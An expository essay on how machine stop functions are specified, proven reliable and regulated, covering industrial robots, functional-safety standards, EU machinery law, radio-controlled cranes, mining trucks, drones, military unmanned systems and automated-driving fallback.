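ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. A weak arm may be harmless when carrying a sponge but dangerous when fitted with a knife. Very weak, light and slow robots now have their own class, Class I, with easier control requirements. However, OSHA warns that even a robot with a 3 kg payload can be part of a very dangerous application.

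Connected robots brought in two more subjects, cybersecurity (as far as it affects safety) and single point of control. An intruder who can change a speed limit or a protected zone can defeat a stop without touching the button. Single point of control means that while a technician with a handheld controller is standing beside the arm, a colleague at another console must not be able to start it.

The European Commission published the references of both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so robots that conform to them are now presumed to meet the corresponding EU requirements. IBF Solutions notes that a copyright dispute over harmonised standards had put publication in doubt.

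### Monitored standstill

A robot that cuts its power each time a worker loads a part wastes time. In a monitored standstill, the motors keep their power and hold the arm still while a separate safety function checks for movement. If the arm moves more than it should, the safety function cuts the power. When the worker leaves, the robot can resume work without powering up again.

This is a category 2 stop with monitoring added. The 2012 American edition of the robot standard included it as a "safety-rated monitored stop", one of four types of collaborative operation listed by the trade magazine ISHN. In the 2025 edition of Part 1, ISO instead places "monitored-standstill" among the general safety functions, next to the limits on stopping time and distance.

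The safety of a monitored standstill depends on how quickly the supervisor detects a fault. If the arm starts to move by mistake and the supervisor takes 0.1 s to detect the motion and close the brakes, an arm that accelerates evenly to 0.5 m/s in that time moves about 2.5 cm, plus whatever it travels while braking. That may be acceptable if the worker's hand is 20 cm away, but not if the hand is between the gripper and the table. Monitored standstill therefore suits planned pauses and does not replace an emergency stop. Holding a machine still with its power on also comes up in arguments about weapons that hold fire.

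### Rules that work outside a factory

Several of these rules can also apply outside fenced areas and factories. One is that the designer, rather than the person pressing the button, should work out what a stop will do. This is possible only if the machine has an acceptable end state whenever someone might press the button. A single end state is enough for a bench saw, but an aircraft needs several, and its designers have to work out in advance when each applies.

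Designers of any machine can also list which parts must lose power in an emergency stop and which must keep it. An armed vehicle on a slope still needs its brakes after its gun is disabled, just as a grinder may still need its magnetic chuck. A single master switch for the whole vehicle could disable the gun but also let the vehicle roll.

The rules for latching and reset carry over easily to weapons. A stop command should last until somebody deliberately cancels it, and cancelling it should not start anything. This matters more on a machine with several operators, because the person who resets the stop may not know why a colleague ordered it.

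Weapon designers can use the distance formula's method but not its numbers. They can measure the slowest stop and work out how far people and the hazard could move in that time. But a gun's projectile leaves the machine, and ISO 13855 rightly excludes ejected objects, so the stop has to finish before the shot. If the chain from button to firing circuit takes 0.3 s, pressing the button 0.2 s before the shot is too late, however reliable the button is.

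## Proving that a stop function works: reliability and certification, 1998 to 2027

A stop that was fast enough when a machine left the factory can still fail when someone needs it. A relay's contacts can weld together, damp can get into a connector, and a valve left unmoved for a year can stick. Engineers cannot rule out such faults, so they set a limit on how often faults may happen and show that the design stays within it. They call this functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed.

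Computers made it urgent to prove that stop functions work, because an engineer can list the few ways a relay fails but not all the ways a microprocessor does. According to Brazendale (1995), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987, and the reaction to the guidelines showed a demand for a general standard. That standard was IEC 61508, which began to appear in December 1998 with IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998). It covers all kinds of electronic safety systems, from refinery valves to railway signals. Machine builders commonly use a simpler standard, ISO 13849-1, which reached its fourth edition in 2023.

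### From a risk to a required level

The designer starts by specifying each safety function in writing. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, lists what the specification must contain, including the triggering event, the reaction that leads to the safe state, the permitted response time, the required reliability, the machine's behaviour when it loses power and the conditions for a restart. This covers all seven questions in the first section except who checks. Someone must review the specification before design begins, because a very reliable circuit can still cut the wrong supply.

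The required reliability depends on the risk. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1* describes a graph that designers use to find the required performance level. They judge whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether people could avoid the harm once they saw it coming.

Suppose a worker reaches into a robot's cell every few minutes to load a part, and a blow from the arm could fracture his skull. The exposure is frequent and the possible injury is serious. The graph gives level d if the arm moves slowly enough for him to step back, and level e if it doesn't. If he went in only rarely, those levels would drop to c and d. A machine that could do no more than bruise him would need level c at most.

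Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column shows what this means for one machine that runs 8,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 to 12.5 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 12.5 to 42 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 42 to 125 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 125 to 1,250 years |
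| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,250 years |

IEC 61508 has its own scale, safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Measured by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, SIL 1 covers performance levels b and c, SIL 2 matches d and SIL 3 matches e.

These figures apply to each safety function separately, and a modern machine has many. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) writes that the 2011 robot standard required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She works for the robot maker Universal Robots and expects every manufacturer to have gaps to fill.

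A "dangerous" failure is one that leaves the stop unable to work. A fault that stops the machine needlessly isn't classed as dangerous, because a factory loses only some production. An army, unlike a factory or a missile range, would have to limit needless stops as well as dangerous failures.

The graph is also of little help with weapons because its highest severity category covers a single death, with no higher category for several deaths, and people cannot avoid a bullet. Nearly every weapon would be assigned level d or e, whether it fired a rifle round or dropped a 500 kg bomb.

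### Two channels, self-tests and shared faults

A single chain of well-tried parts can reach level c at most. To reach a higher level, designers usually add a second channel. The emergency-stop button might open two separate contacts, each driving its own relay, so that if one relay welds shut, the other still cuts the power and stops the robot.

The second channel helps only if someone finds out when the first has failed. Otherwise the robot may run for years on one good relay until that relay fails too. The safety electronics therefore compare the channels. If only one relay opens when a worker presses the button, the electronics block the restart until somebody repairs the other relay.

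Alternatively, a designer can keep a single channel and add equipment that tests it automatically. According to DGUV, the tests must normally run at least 100 times as often as people need the stop, or else run when the stop is needed and still prevent the harm. If workers interrupt a light curtain once an hour, the machine must test itself at least every 36 seconds. The tests must also detect at least 60% of dangerous failures in each part of the channel, compared with 99% in the most demanding two-channel designs.

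Two channels can be far more reliable than one if their failures are independent. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about once in 11 years, and the electronics compare the channels once a day. Each channel then has a 0.00024 chance of failing on a given day. The chance that both fail on the same day is 0.00024², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ when converted to an hourly rate, which is far inside level e.

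But some faults, called common-cause failures, hit both channels at once. A voltage surge can destroy both relays, or both may come from the same bad batch. If just 2% of failures are shared, the pair fails at 2% of 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. That is about 80 times the rate at which both channels would fail by coincidence, and it drops the design to level d. Engineers counter common-cause failures by running the cables separately, protecting against surges and using different technologies for the two channels. The 1996 mine protocol's requirement for a component that runs out, rather than a second timer, follows the same reasoning.

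A weapon is more exposed than a factory robot to faults that disable both channels of its stop function at once. Heat, vibration and launch shock reach every part of the weapon together. An enemy may also look for a single way to defeat both channels, and factory failure statistics don't account for deliberate attacks of this kind.

### Failures per hour and failures on demand

A robot's protective stop with a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour is within level d. If the robot runs 8,000 hours a year, its stop will have 0.004 dangerous failures a year on average, or one per 250 machine-years. A workshop with one such robot will probably never see a failure, but a company with 1,000 should expect four a year. A failure can lead to injury only if someone needs the stop before the electronics or a technician finds the fault.

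A shut-off valve in a chemical plant may do nothing for years and then have to close once. What matters is whether it has already failed when the order comes. If its failure rate is λ and a technician tests it fully at intervals of T, the average chance of finding it dead is roughly λ × T / 2, because a fault will on average have been there for half the interval. With the same rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one test a year:

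5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0022

The chance that the stop function fails when called averages about 0.2%. It rises from close to zero just after a test to about 0.4% just before the next one.

IEC 61508 has a second set of limits for such devices, based on the probability of failure on demand. PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives the range for SIL 2 as 0.1% to 1%, so this valve would qualify. ISO 13849-1 does not cover the valve. DGUV explains that the standard applies only to functions needed more than once a year and refers designers to IEC 61508 for the rest.

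The on-demand calculation fits stored weapons much better. Suppose a loitering munition spends ten years in a depot and then flies for an hour, and its stop circuit has the failure rate used above. The chance that the circuit fails during the flight is one in two million. But if nobody tested it during those ten years, the chance that it had already failed before launch is about 4%. An hourly figure on a data sheet would leave out nearly all of the risk. The 4% estimate assumes that the failure rate stays constant in storage. For seals and batteries it often doesn't, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

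Tests also miss some faults. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of dangerous faults and the device stays in service for 20 years. The faults that the test can find still contribute about 0.2%, but the other 10% accumulate for all 20 years and add another 0.4%. This matters for self-destructing munitions because a technician can check only that a signal reaches the firing circuit.

The buyer can fix the test interval in the contract. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* reports advice to plant operators to always specify the shortest retest period they will accept, since otherwise a supplier may sell them a cheap component that needs constant testing. A part that fails ten times as often can still achieve 0.2%, but only if somebody tests it every five weeks. An infantry unit in the field probably wouldn't manage to test that often, though a repair depot might.

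### Why testing alone is not enough

It might seem simpler to press the button many times and count the failures. For high reliability this takes more trials than most makers can afford. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that a stop works at least 999 times in 1,000, the target that American missile ranges use. A device that only just falls short of this would pass n trials in a row with a probability of about 0.999ⁿ. The tester needs that probability to fall to 5%:

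n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The device must pass about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to about 4,700. A maker would need to run machines for about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that a stop function meets the upper limit of level d. That would take roughly 340 years with one machine, or three and a half years with a hundred.

Engineers estimate a stop function's reliability mostly by calculation, as fuze designers do, using failure rates from manufacturers' tests and field records and an allowance for faults that affect several parts at once. They then run a limited number of tests to check that the machine matches the calculation. This works well when the parts are standard and their failures are mostly random. If the field records come from clean, heated factories, the result may not hold for a vehicle in desert dust.

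### Software and learned controllers

Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the triggering inputs arrive. A failure rate per hour therefore means little, so both standards mainly regulate how people write and check the code. DGUV describes a sequence of specification, design and coding, with a review or test for each step, and a shorter version for simple programs built from validated blocks. For example, a program that cuts the power when either of two contacts opens has only four possible combinations of inputs, so a reviewer can check them all.

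Nobody can test every possible input to a learned controller, such as a neural network trained to find people in camera images, because even a small image has too many possible values. The network may run exactly as intended on a fault-free chip and still miss a man in a white coat against a white wall. A self-test can show that the chip calculates correctly, but not that the network has found the man. A second copy of the network would miss him too, and so might a different network trained on the same pictures.

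Counting trials doesn't solve the problem either. If the network passes 3,000 trials, that is evidence about similar conditions, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Retraining may change the network's behaviour under any conditions, so the count has to start again. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. Developers of driverless cars, who cannot easily avoid learned controllers, rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that combine several kinds of evidence.

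Machine builders can take the simpler approach of keeping the stop path separate from the controller. The learned controller moves the robot arm, while the emergency-stop button and the light curtain act directly on relays that cut the motor power. The controller cannot hold those relays closed. The designer can therefore calculate the reliability of the relays alone and assume that the controller will eventually do the worst possible thing, much as the US Army's fuze reviewers assume that software will fail.

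Separating the stop path from a weapon's learned software has two limits. First, a simple device must be able to recognise the danger. A light curtain can detect an arm crossing a line, and a separate unit in a weapon could similarly enforce a time limit or a map boundary. But a relay can't tell a soldier from a farmer, and if only the learned software can notice the mistake, a working stop path may never receive a command. Second, cutting something off must lead to a safe state. This is usually true of a firing circuit but not of an aircraft, whose separate stop path needs its own autopilot and is therefore much harder to prove reliable.

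### Who checks

In the European Union, the maker usually checks its own machine. The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies, but *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces it from 20 January 2027. Under this Machinery Regulation, the maker of an ordinary machine assesses the risks, compiles the technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Lawmakers reasoned in the preamble to the signed text, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), that the manufacturer is best placed to do the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail.

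The manufacturer also has the most to gain from a favourable result. To offset this, national authorities can demand the documents, including source code where they need it to check compliance. They can also order a product off the market if it proves dangerous, even if it meets every requirement.

More dangerous machinery may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work. It can examine the design of one type, inspect a single machine or audit the maker's whole quality system. The European Union has sorted the machinery that may need one into two lists:

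| Type of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most machines; emergency-stop devices | The maker |
| Annex I, Part B | Circular saws, presses, devices that detect people, safety logic units | The maker if it follows harmonised standards covering all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle lifts, cartridge-powered nail guns, self-evolving safety functions based on machine learning | Always a notified body |

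A company can sell an emergency-stop button on its own declaration of conformity. A light curtain needs an outside examiner only if its maker departs from the standards.

A machine that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard addresses, but only while the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal. In the European edition of the 2025 robot standard, ISO matches clauses to requirements one by one, and the entry for hazards due to the mobility of machinery reads "Not covered". A conforming robot arm mounted on wheels is therefore not presumed to meet the requirements on those hazards.

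Machines still need checks after they are sold, because brakes wear and people bypass guards. The European Union requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, and to supply any special equipment needed for the tests. A separate EU directive on work equipment makes employers responsible for periodic inspection where wear could create a danger. In Britain, users must likewise satisfy themselves that a safety installation is right, according to Process Engineering.

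A substantial modification can make a new full assessment necessary. A physical or digital change is substantial if the maker did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the maker's legal duties and must reassess the affected machinery. An update that the maker foresaw is not a substantial modification, because the original risk assessment should already have covered it. A maker can therefore avoid many reassessments by foreseeing changes, but it must justify each prediction in its documents.

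### Self-evolving safety functions and autonomous mobile machines

The new Regulation requires a third party to assess self-evolving safety functions. In the preamble, the European Union cites their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons. The requirement does not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

A common kind of system falls between the two, because developers often train a network and then freeze it before installing it, so it has learned but no longer changes. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG, takes the broad view that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs a notified body. The words "self-evolving behaviour" can also support a narrower reading that excludes frozen networks. The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a frozen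 network is just as hard to inspect and can miss the same man in the white coat.

The European Union also limits what a machine may change through learning. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings where that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data available for a year. Logs of safety software versions must remain available for five years. Makers of circuit-breakers never had to include malicious attacks in their failure rates, but control systems must withstand those that are reasonably foreseeable.

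Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this is not enough. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to machinery law. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The Regulation's one-year recording rule would partly fill that gap if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But the records are only for demonstrating conformity to a national authority that asks for them, so the driver and the safety representative might never see them.

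For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors, the Regulation introduces a supervisor. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry group CEMA, the machine must send this person information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. The option of moving to a safe position is useful because a tractor that halts on a level crossing is in more danger than one that drives on for 20 metres.

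The Regulation excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. In the preamble, the European Union says it excluded weapons to avoid legislating twice, and refers to a directive on acquiring and possessing them. That directive mainly covers who may own a gun, and does not specify a failure rate for the stop function of an autonomous weapon. An ordinary driverless carrier that an army buys from a civilian catalogue still has to comply with the Regulation, because it was not specially designed for military use. If soldiers then mount a gun on it, they create a new hazard that would normally require a reassessment, but the Regulation no longer requires one because the carrier has become a weapon.

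## Stopping machines by radio: mobile machines, drones and military robots

A factory robot's emergency-stop button is normally wired to the relays that cut its power, so a break in the wire interrupts the current and stops the robot. A radio link has no such current. If the receiver on a radio-controlled crane picks up nothing, the operator may have no command to give, or may be pressing the stop button on a transmitter with a flat battery. Designers therefore make the transmitter send messages continuously and the machine stop when they cease. This suits a crane, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and an armed robot that stops moving may still be able to shoot.

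### Half a second of silence

IEC 60204-1 has a clause on cableless control and refers designers to a separate standard, IEC 62745, for this topic (IEC, 2016). IEC published that standard in 2017 for the radio and infrared controls that people use to operate machines. The operator's unit is called the remote station, and the unit on the machine is called the base station.

The remote station sends small packets of data called frames. A frame can contain the operator's commands, an address that keeps nearby cranes from responding, and a code for detecting transmission errors. When the operator isn't touching the controls, the station can send neutral frames, which maintain the radio link without moving the crane. The base station accepts a frame as valid only if it passes the error check and has the right address.

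If no valid frame arrives within a set time, the base station must automatically trigger a stop. A risk assessment of the machine determines this time. IEC recommends a maximum of 0.5 seconds, but a maker with good reasons can choose a longer time.

A stop triggered by radio silence is called a passive stop. In an active stop, the operator presses a button and the remote station transmits a stop command, which is quicker because the machine doesn't have to wait for a timeout. Suppose a radio-controlled loader is moving at 2 m/s when its link fails. It travels 1 m during a half-second timeout, another 0.2 m while its controls take 0.1 s to react, and 1 m more if it then brakes at 2 m/s² (2² / (2 × 2) = 1), for a total of 2.2 m. If the link is working and a stop command takes 0.05 s to arrive, the loader stops after 1.3 m.

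A shorter wait would reduce the distance but cause needless stops. Suppose the remote station sends 20 frames a second and interference destroys 10% of them at random. A machine that waited only 0.1 s would stop whenever it missed two frames in a row, about every 5.5 seconds. With a wait of 0.5 s, it would stop only after missing ten in a row, about once in 18 years of continuous use. But real losses come in clusters. A steel pillar can block every frame for several seconds, and the loader will then stop however good its radio is.

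A corrupted frame that passes as valid can be worse than a lost one, since it might turn "lower" into "raise". For safety functions, IEC limits the hourly rate of such errors, Λ, to less than 1% of the function's specified rate of dangerous failures:

Λ = R × ν × b

R is the chance that an error in a frame goes undetected, ν is the number of safety messages per hour and b is the number of base stations listening. If the function is allowed to fail dangerously once in a million hours, Λ must be below 10⁻⁸. A single base station that receives 20 messages a second gets 72,000 an hour, so errors can go undetected in no more than about one frame in seven trillion. The maker must assume that the radio channel corrupts one bit in 1,000, unless the maker can prove a lower rate.

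Each safety-related stop must reach at least performance level c, and no single fault in the radio system may disable it. The automatic stop must be at least as reliable as any other safety-related stop in the system. The operator must also have an easy way to stop the remote station from transmitting, such as a battery that comes out without tools, so that she can still stop the machine if the stop button jams.

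Some radio stop buttons work only while their remote station is in control of the machine. IEC reserves red on a yellow background for emergency stops that work at all times. Otherwise, someone might pick up a spare transmitter and press what looks like an emergency stop without stopping the machine.

The machine must not restart just because the signal returns. Suppose the operator walks behind the pillar with the crane's "lower" lever pressed. When she comes out, the base station ignores the lever until it has received a neutral frame, so she has to let go and press again. A manual stop sent before the link failed stays in force until a person resets it at the remote station it came from. Switching the power off and on does not clear it.

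### Jamming and replay

IEC circulated a draft second edition for a vote that closed in February 2026. It adds a clause on cybersecurity and grades of protection against jamming and "record and replay" attacks. It would also require some means of preventing unauthorised use, such as a key switch or access code, which the 2017 edition requires only where needed.

A crane stops when jamming blocks its radio signal. This costs its owner money but seldom hurts anyone. An enemy who could disarm a weapon this way, however, would gain a great deal.

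Replay is more dangerous for the crane. An attacker records valid frames and sends them again later, perhaps after the operator has pulled out the battery. If the base station accepts the copies, it does not detect the loss of signal and the passive stop never happens. The designer can prevent this by putting a running number in every frame, protecting it with a secret key and having the base station reject any number it has already received.

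The draft also notes that the emergency stop on a remote station must not be the machine's only one. A bystander next to the crane won't be carrying the transmitter, so he needs a button within reach.

### Driverless machines in mines

A person with a transmitter usually watches one machine, but a mine may have dozens of driverless trucks, with supervisors in a control room far away. ISO 17757 is the safety standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving. Its first edition listed an "all-stop system" and a "remote stop system" under separate headings (ISO, 2017). The current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (ISO, 2019), covers the supporting systems and infrastructure as well as the machines, but leaves ordinary remote control to ISO 15817.

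A mine needs to be able to stop one machine without stopping them all. Suppose it has 20 trucks, each of which loses its radio link once in 100 hours. If every lost link stopped the whole fleet, the mine would halt every five hours on average. Stopping only the truck that has lost contact would interrupt much less work. But if a person walks into the working area and nobody knows where he is, the supervisor has to stop everything.

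An autonomous truck can steer without a radio link, so it could drive through a gap in coverage. At 10 m/s it would cover 600 m in a minute without being able to receive an all-stop. For the all-stop to work on every truck, each one must stop by itself soon after its link fails, as the crane does. The mine can then reduce needless stops by adding antennas along the haul roads.

Stopping is usually acceptable in a mine because the owner controls who enters and the other vehicles can receive the halted truck's location. Robotaxis that lose contact on a public street don't have that advantage.

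A truck can also lose its position while its radio link works perfectly. In *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), the British standards body BSI describes its own edition and says the requirements ensure that a machine can remain in a safe state even if one of its positioning mechanisms fails or deteriorates. For example, a truck that loses its satellite position might use a laser scanner to follow the edge of the road until it stops.

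### Hover, return, land or terminate

Suppose a 2 kg quadcopter is flying at 10 m/s, 60 m above the ground, and its motors lose power when the radio link fails. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for 3.5 seconds, travels 35 m horizontally and hits the ground at 35.7 m/s, or about 129 km/h. If the quadcopter were set to cut power after half a second without a signal, a short radio dropout would be far more dangerous than continuing the flight.

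Drone designers commonly use a series of increasingly drastic responses to a lost radio link. The aircraft first waits for the link to return, then acts on its own if it doesn't.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Motors, flight controller, position sensing | The battery runs down |
| Return to the launch point | The same, plus a clear route and enough battery | Hitting an obstacle or running out of power on the way |
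| Land on the spot | Motors, flight controller, height sensing | Coming down on a road, on water or on people |
| Terminate the flight | A cut-off circuit, perhaps a parachute | Falling onto whatever is below |

An aeroplane cannot hover, so it circles instead.

The battery limits how long the aircraft can wait before it moves to the next step. A quadcopter 2 km from its launch point needs 200 seconds to fly back at 10 m/s and 30 seconds to descend at 2 m/s. If it hovers for a minute first, it needs 290 seconds of battery life. A headwind of 5 m/s doubles the flight back to 400 seconds and raises the total to 490. The software therefore has to keep recalculating the battery life needed, and land the aircraft on the spot if it can no longer get home.

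The flight controller carries out the first three responses, so none of them helps if it has failed. Termination has to work even then, so the cut-off circuit needs to be independent of the flight controller, as on the missile ranges. The circuit also has to act early. If it takes one second to detect that a drone flying at 15 m/s is leaving its permitted area, and the drone then falls for 3.5 seconds, it can travel about 68 m before it hits the ground, so nobody should be within that distance of the boundary.

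The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) describes a less drastic design, taken from the standard ASTM F3269-17 for unmanned aircraft. A safety monitor checks flight software that is too complex or adaptive to verify fully. If the software misbehaves, the monitor switches control to simple recovery functions, which engineers can test much more thoroughly. A recovery function might level the wings and turn the aircraft back towards its permitted area. This is a version of the separate stop path on a factory robot, but it has to keep the aircraft flying instead of opening a relay.

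### The Pentagon's safety precepts

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide is for people who design and buy unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels. It updates the department's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which experts from the armed services, NASA, industry and universities helped to draft. Both guides consist mainly of "precepts", general safety objectives that leave the technical solution to the designer.

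The 2007 authors compared their precepts with more than 115 existing policies, standards and other documents. Departmental policy did not cover what an unmanned system must do when it loses its command link, though individual services' policies partly did. Neither departmental nor service policy covered the ability to abort an operation and return to a safe state, or the precept that people should treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify that it is safe.

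The main precepts on stopping changed between the two editions:

| Subject | 2007 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Must go to a "pre-determined and expected state and mode" | Should go to a safe state after a predefined time; the control unit should notify the operator at once |
| Abort | An authorised person or system must be able to return it to a safe state, "if possible" | Should have an abort function that leads to a safe state |
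| Start-up and mode changes | Must start in the intended state, change modes safely and verifiably, and avoid hazardous combinations | The same, as a recommendation |
| Serious failure | Must have contingencies | Should go to a safe state chosen in advance |
| Recovery | Must be safe | Should be safe "if recovery is intended" |

Most of the 2007 precepts use "shall" and the 2021 ones use "should". This matters less than it seems to, because the 2007 edition was also only a guide and used "shall" to show the degree of concern.

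The change in the last row matters more. The 2007 definition of an unmanned system covers only systems designed to return or be recoverable and excludes missiles, so a loitering munition built only to crash into its target does not fit. The newer wording can include systems that never come back, and the Department of Defense now also asks that self-destruction leave no unexploded ordnance. An unmanned system should alert its operator before it destroys itself, but a weapon that has lost its link to the operator may be unable to, so its maker has to decide in advance whether it should self-destruct without warning.

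### Safe but still armed

The 2021 wording on lost link calls for a safe state rather than an expected one, but this is not necessarily stricter. Both guides define a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. Both give the example of "weapons armed", which is not a safe state during transport but is one when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". A robot that loses its link during an attack could therefore go to its safe state and remain able to fire.

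Another passage in the 2021 guide is stricter about start-up, when safe states should leave propulsion deactivated and the weapons disabled. That makes sense for a ground robot in a depot but not for an aircraft in flight, and the Department of Defense accepts that safe states may differ between, for example, training, underwater and airborne use. The term "safe state" alone therefore does not guarantee that a lost link will deactivate the weapon, so a buyer who wants that should specify it in the contract.

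The effect of losing the radio link also depends on whether the weapon needs approval to attack. The 2021 guide introduces "deterministic checkpoints", where a person or a simple, verifiable program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. A semi-autonomous weapon waits there for approval, so if that approval must come from an operator by radio and the link fails, it does not attack. A supervised autonomous weapon continues unless somebody intervenes, so the same failure lets the attack go ahead.

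The rule on firing reduces this problem. In both editions, firing a weapon requires at least two independent messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action. The guides add that both messages should not originate within the launching platform. This could mean that neither message may come from the platform, or only that they may not both come from it. Either way, at least one must come from outside, so a platform that has lost all contact should not be able to start firing. This protects much better than an abort button, which needs a working link at the moment of danger.

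The protection has gaps, however. The 2021 edition allows the "control entity" that sends such messages to be software rather than a person, and it permits weapons release with that software's consent if an operator has set or verified the criteria. The rule also concerns the start of firing, and the link may fail after that.

### How long a weapon should wait

The Department of Defense lets each programme set the "predefined time" before a safe state. A machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute would fire 5 more rounds in the half second without a signal that IEC allows, but 100 more if the limit were ten seconds. The designer can prevent most of these extra rounds by making the gun fire only while it keeps receiving new commands, much as some cranes move only while the operator holds the lever.

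A half-second limit would be hard to apply to the vehicle itself, because hills and buildings interrupt the signal and a robot that stopped every time would be easy to capture or destroy. The designer could instead give the gun and the vehicle separate timers. The gun could lose permission to fire after half a second without a signal, while the vehicle kept driving for a minute to look for a signal or retrace its route.

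When the link is restored, the robot may receive old messages. A firing command delayed 20 seconds by the network could arrive after the target has left and a civilian has taken its place. The Department of Defense suggests considering a "time of validity" for safety-significant commands, after which the robot would ignore them. It also asks that the robot reject any command that is invalid in its current state and that the control unit notify the operator of the rejection. The department had already warned in 2007 that operators need to be sure they have regained contact with the intended machine.

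### Aborting on a test range and in the field

An abort command can mean several things. The 2021 guide's examples include a switch that immediately halts weapons fire or vehicle movement, and an aircraft that leaves a fixed flight pattern for another waypoint because it has met other traffic. A soldier who presses "abort" on an armed ground robot needs to know whether he has stopped its movement, its weapon or both. Because the meaning varies, the Department of Defense asks designers to identify which functions an abort covers and to include specific measures for testing the transition.

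The guide also covers groups of robots. If one robot fails to carry out a safe-state command meant for the whole group, it must be possible to abort that robot individually. This is likely to matter in large groups. If each of 100 drones has a 99.9% chance of carrying out the command, the chance that all of them do is about 90%. The operator also needs to find out which drones failed, so the drones have to report their state as well as receive the command.

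The examples for ground robots also include safeguards other than the stop command. A convoy vehicle might have duplicate position sensing and control in its steering, so that it can still steer after one fault. Checks that keep a vehicle stable could run on a different processor from its navigation software. Firing a robot's smoke grenades should take several separate actions, so that a knock on the controls doesn't launch one.

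In its guide, the Department of Defense advises programmes to consider letting several operators cease or abort weapon fire on test ranges and in training. Having several stop controls makes sense there, as it does in a factory. In the field, the department asks only that the operator be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". That qualification is reasonable for an underwater robot out of radio range, but it also lets a supplier argue that a reliable abort link would have been too heavy or too expensive.

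The guide links its precepts to the "governable" principle and says they can help operators understand how to disengage or deactivate a system. A programme may depart from them, but it should record its engineering reasons, and the official responsible for accepting the risk should review the result. That official works for the department that wants the weapon, whereas an outside examiner must assess the most dangerous machines sold in Europe.

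## Fallback in automated driving, 2014 to 2022

Cutting the power does not make a moving car safe. At 130 km/h, a car with a dead motor can roll for more than a kilometre, and if its cameras and steering have also lost power, nothing keeps it on the road. Brakes that engage automatically when the power fails, like a robot arm's, would stop it sooner, but perhaps in the fast lane with a lorry close behind. The right place to stop depends on the traffic, the road and the fault, which the designer cannot know in advance. Automated-driving engineers therefore specify the condition the car should end up in and leave the driver or the driving system to decide how to reach it.

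### Driving, fallback and the minimal risk condition

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, issued the first edition in January 2014. That edition adopted most of a German scheme of automation levels and added terms of its own, including "minimal risk condition". SAE wrote the current edition jointly with ISO. J3016 defines terms but sets no requirements for a car to meet.

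The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination. At levels 1 and 2, a human does part of this task and supervises the rest. From level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does the whole task while switched on. At levels 3 and 4, it does so only within its operational design domain, such as motorways in fair weather.

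Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the driving system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves the system's operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. A human can respond by driving on or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, while the driving system always tries to reach a minimal risk condition. Whether the car has left the domain is partly a matter of judgement. A short stretch of faded lane markings need not count, and the system itself determines when conditions have changed enough to need a fallback.

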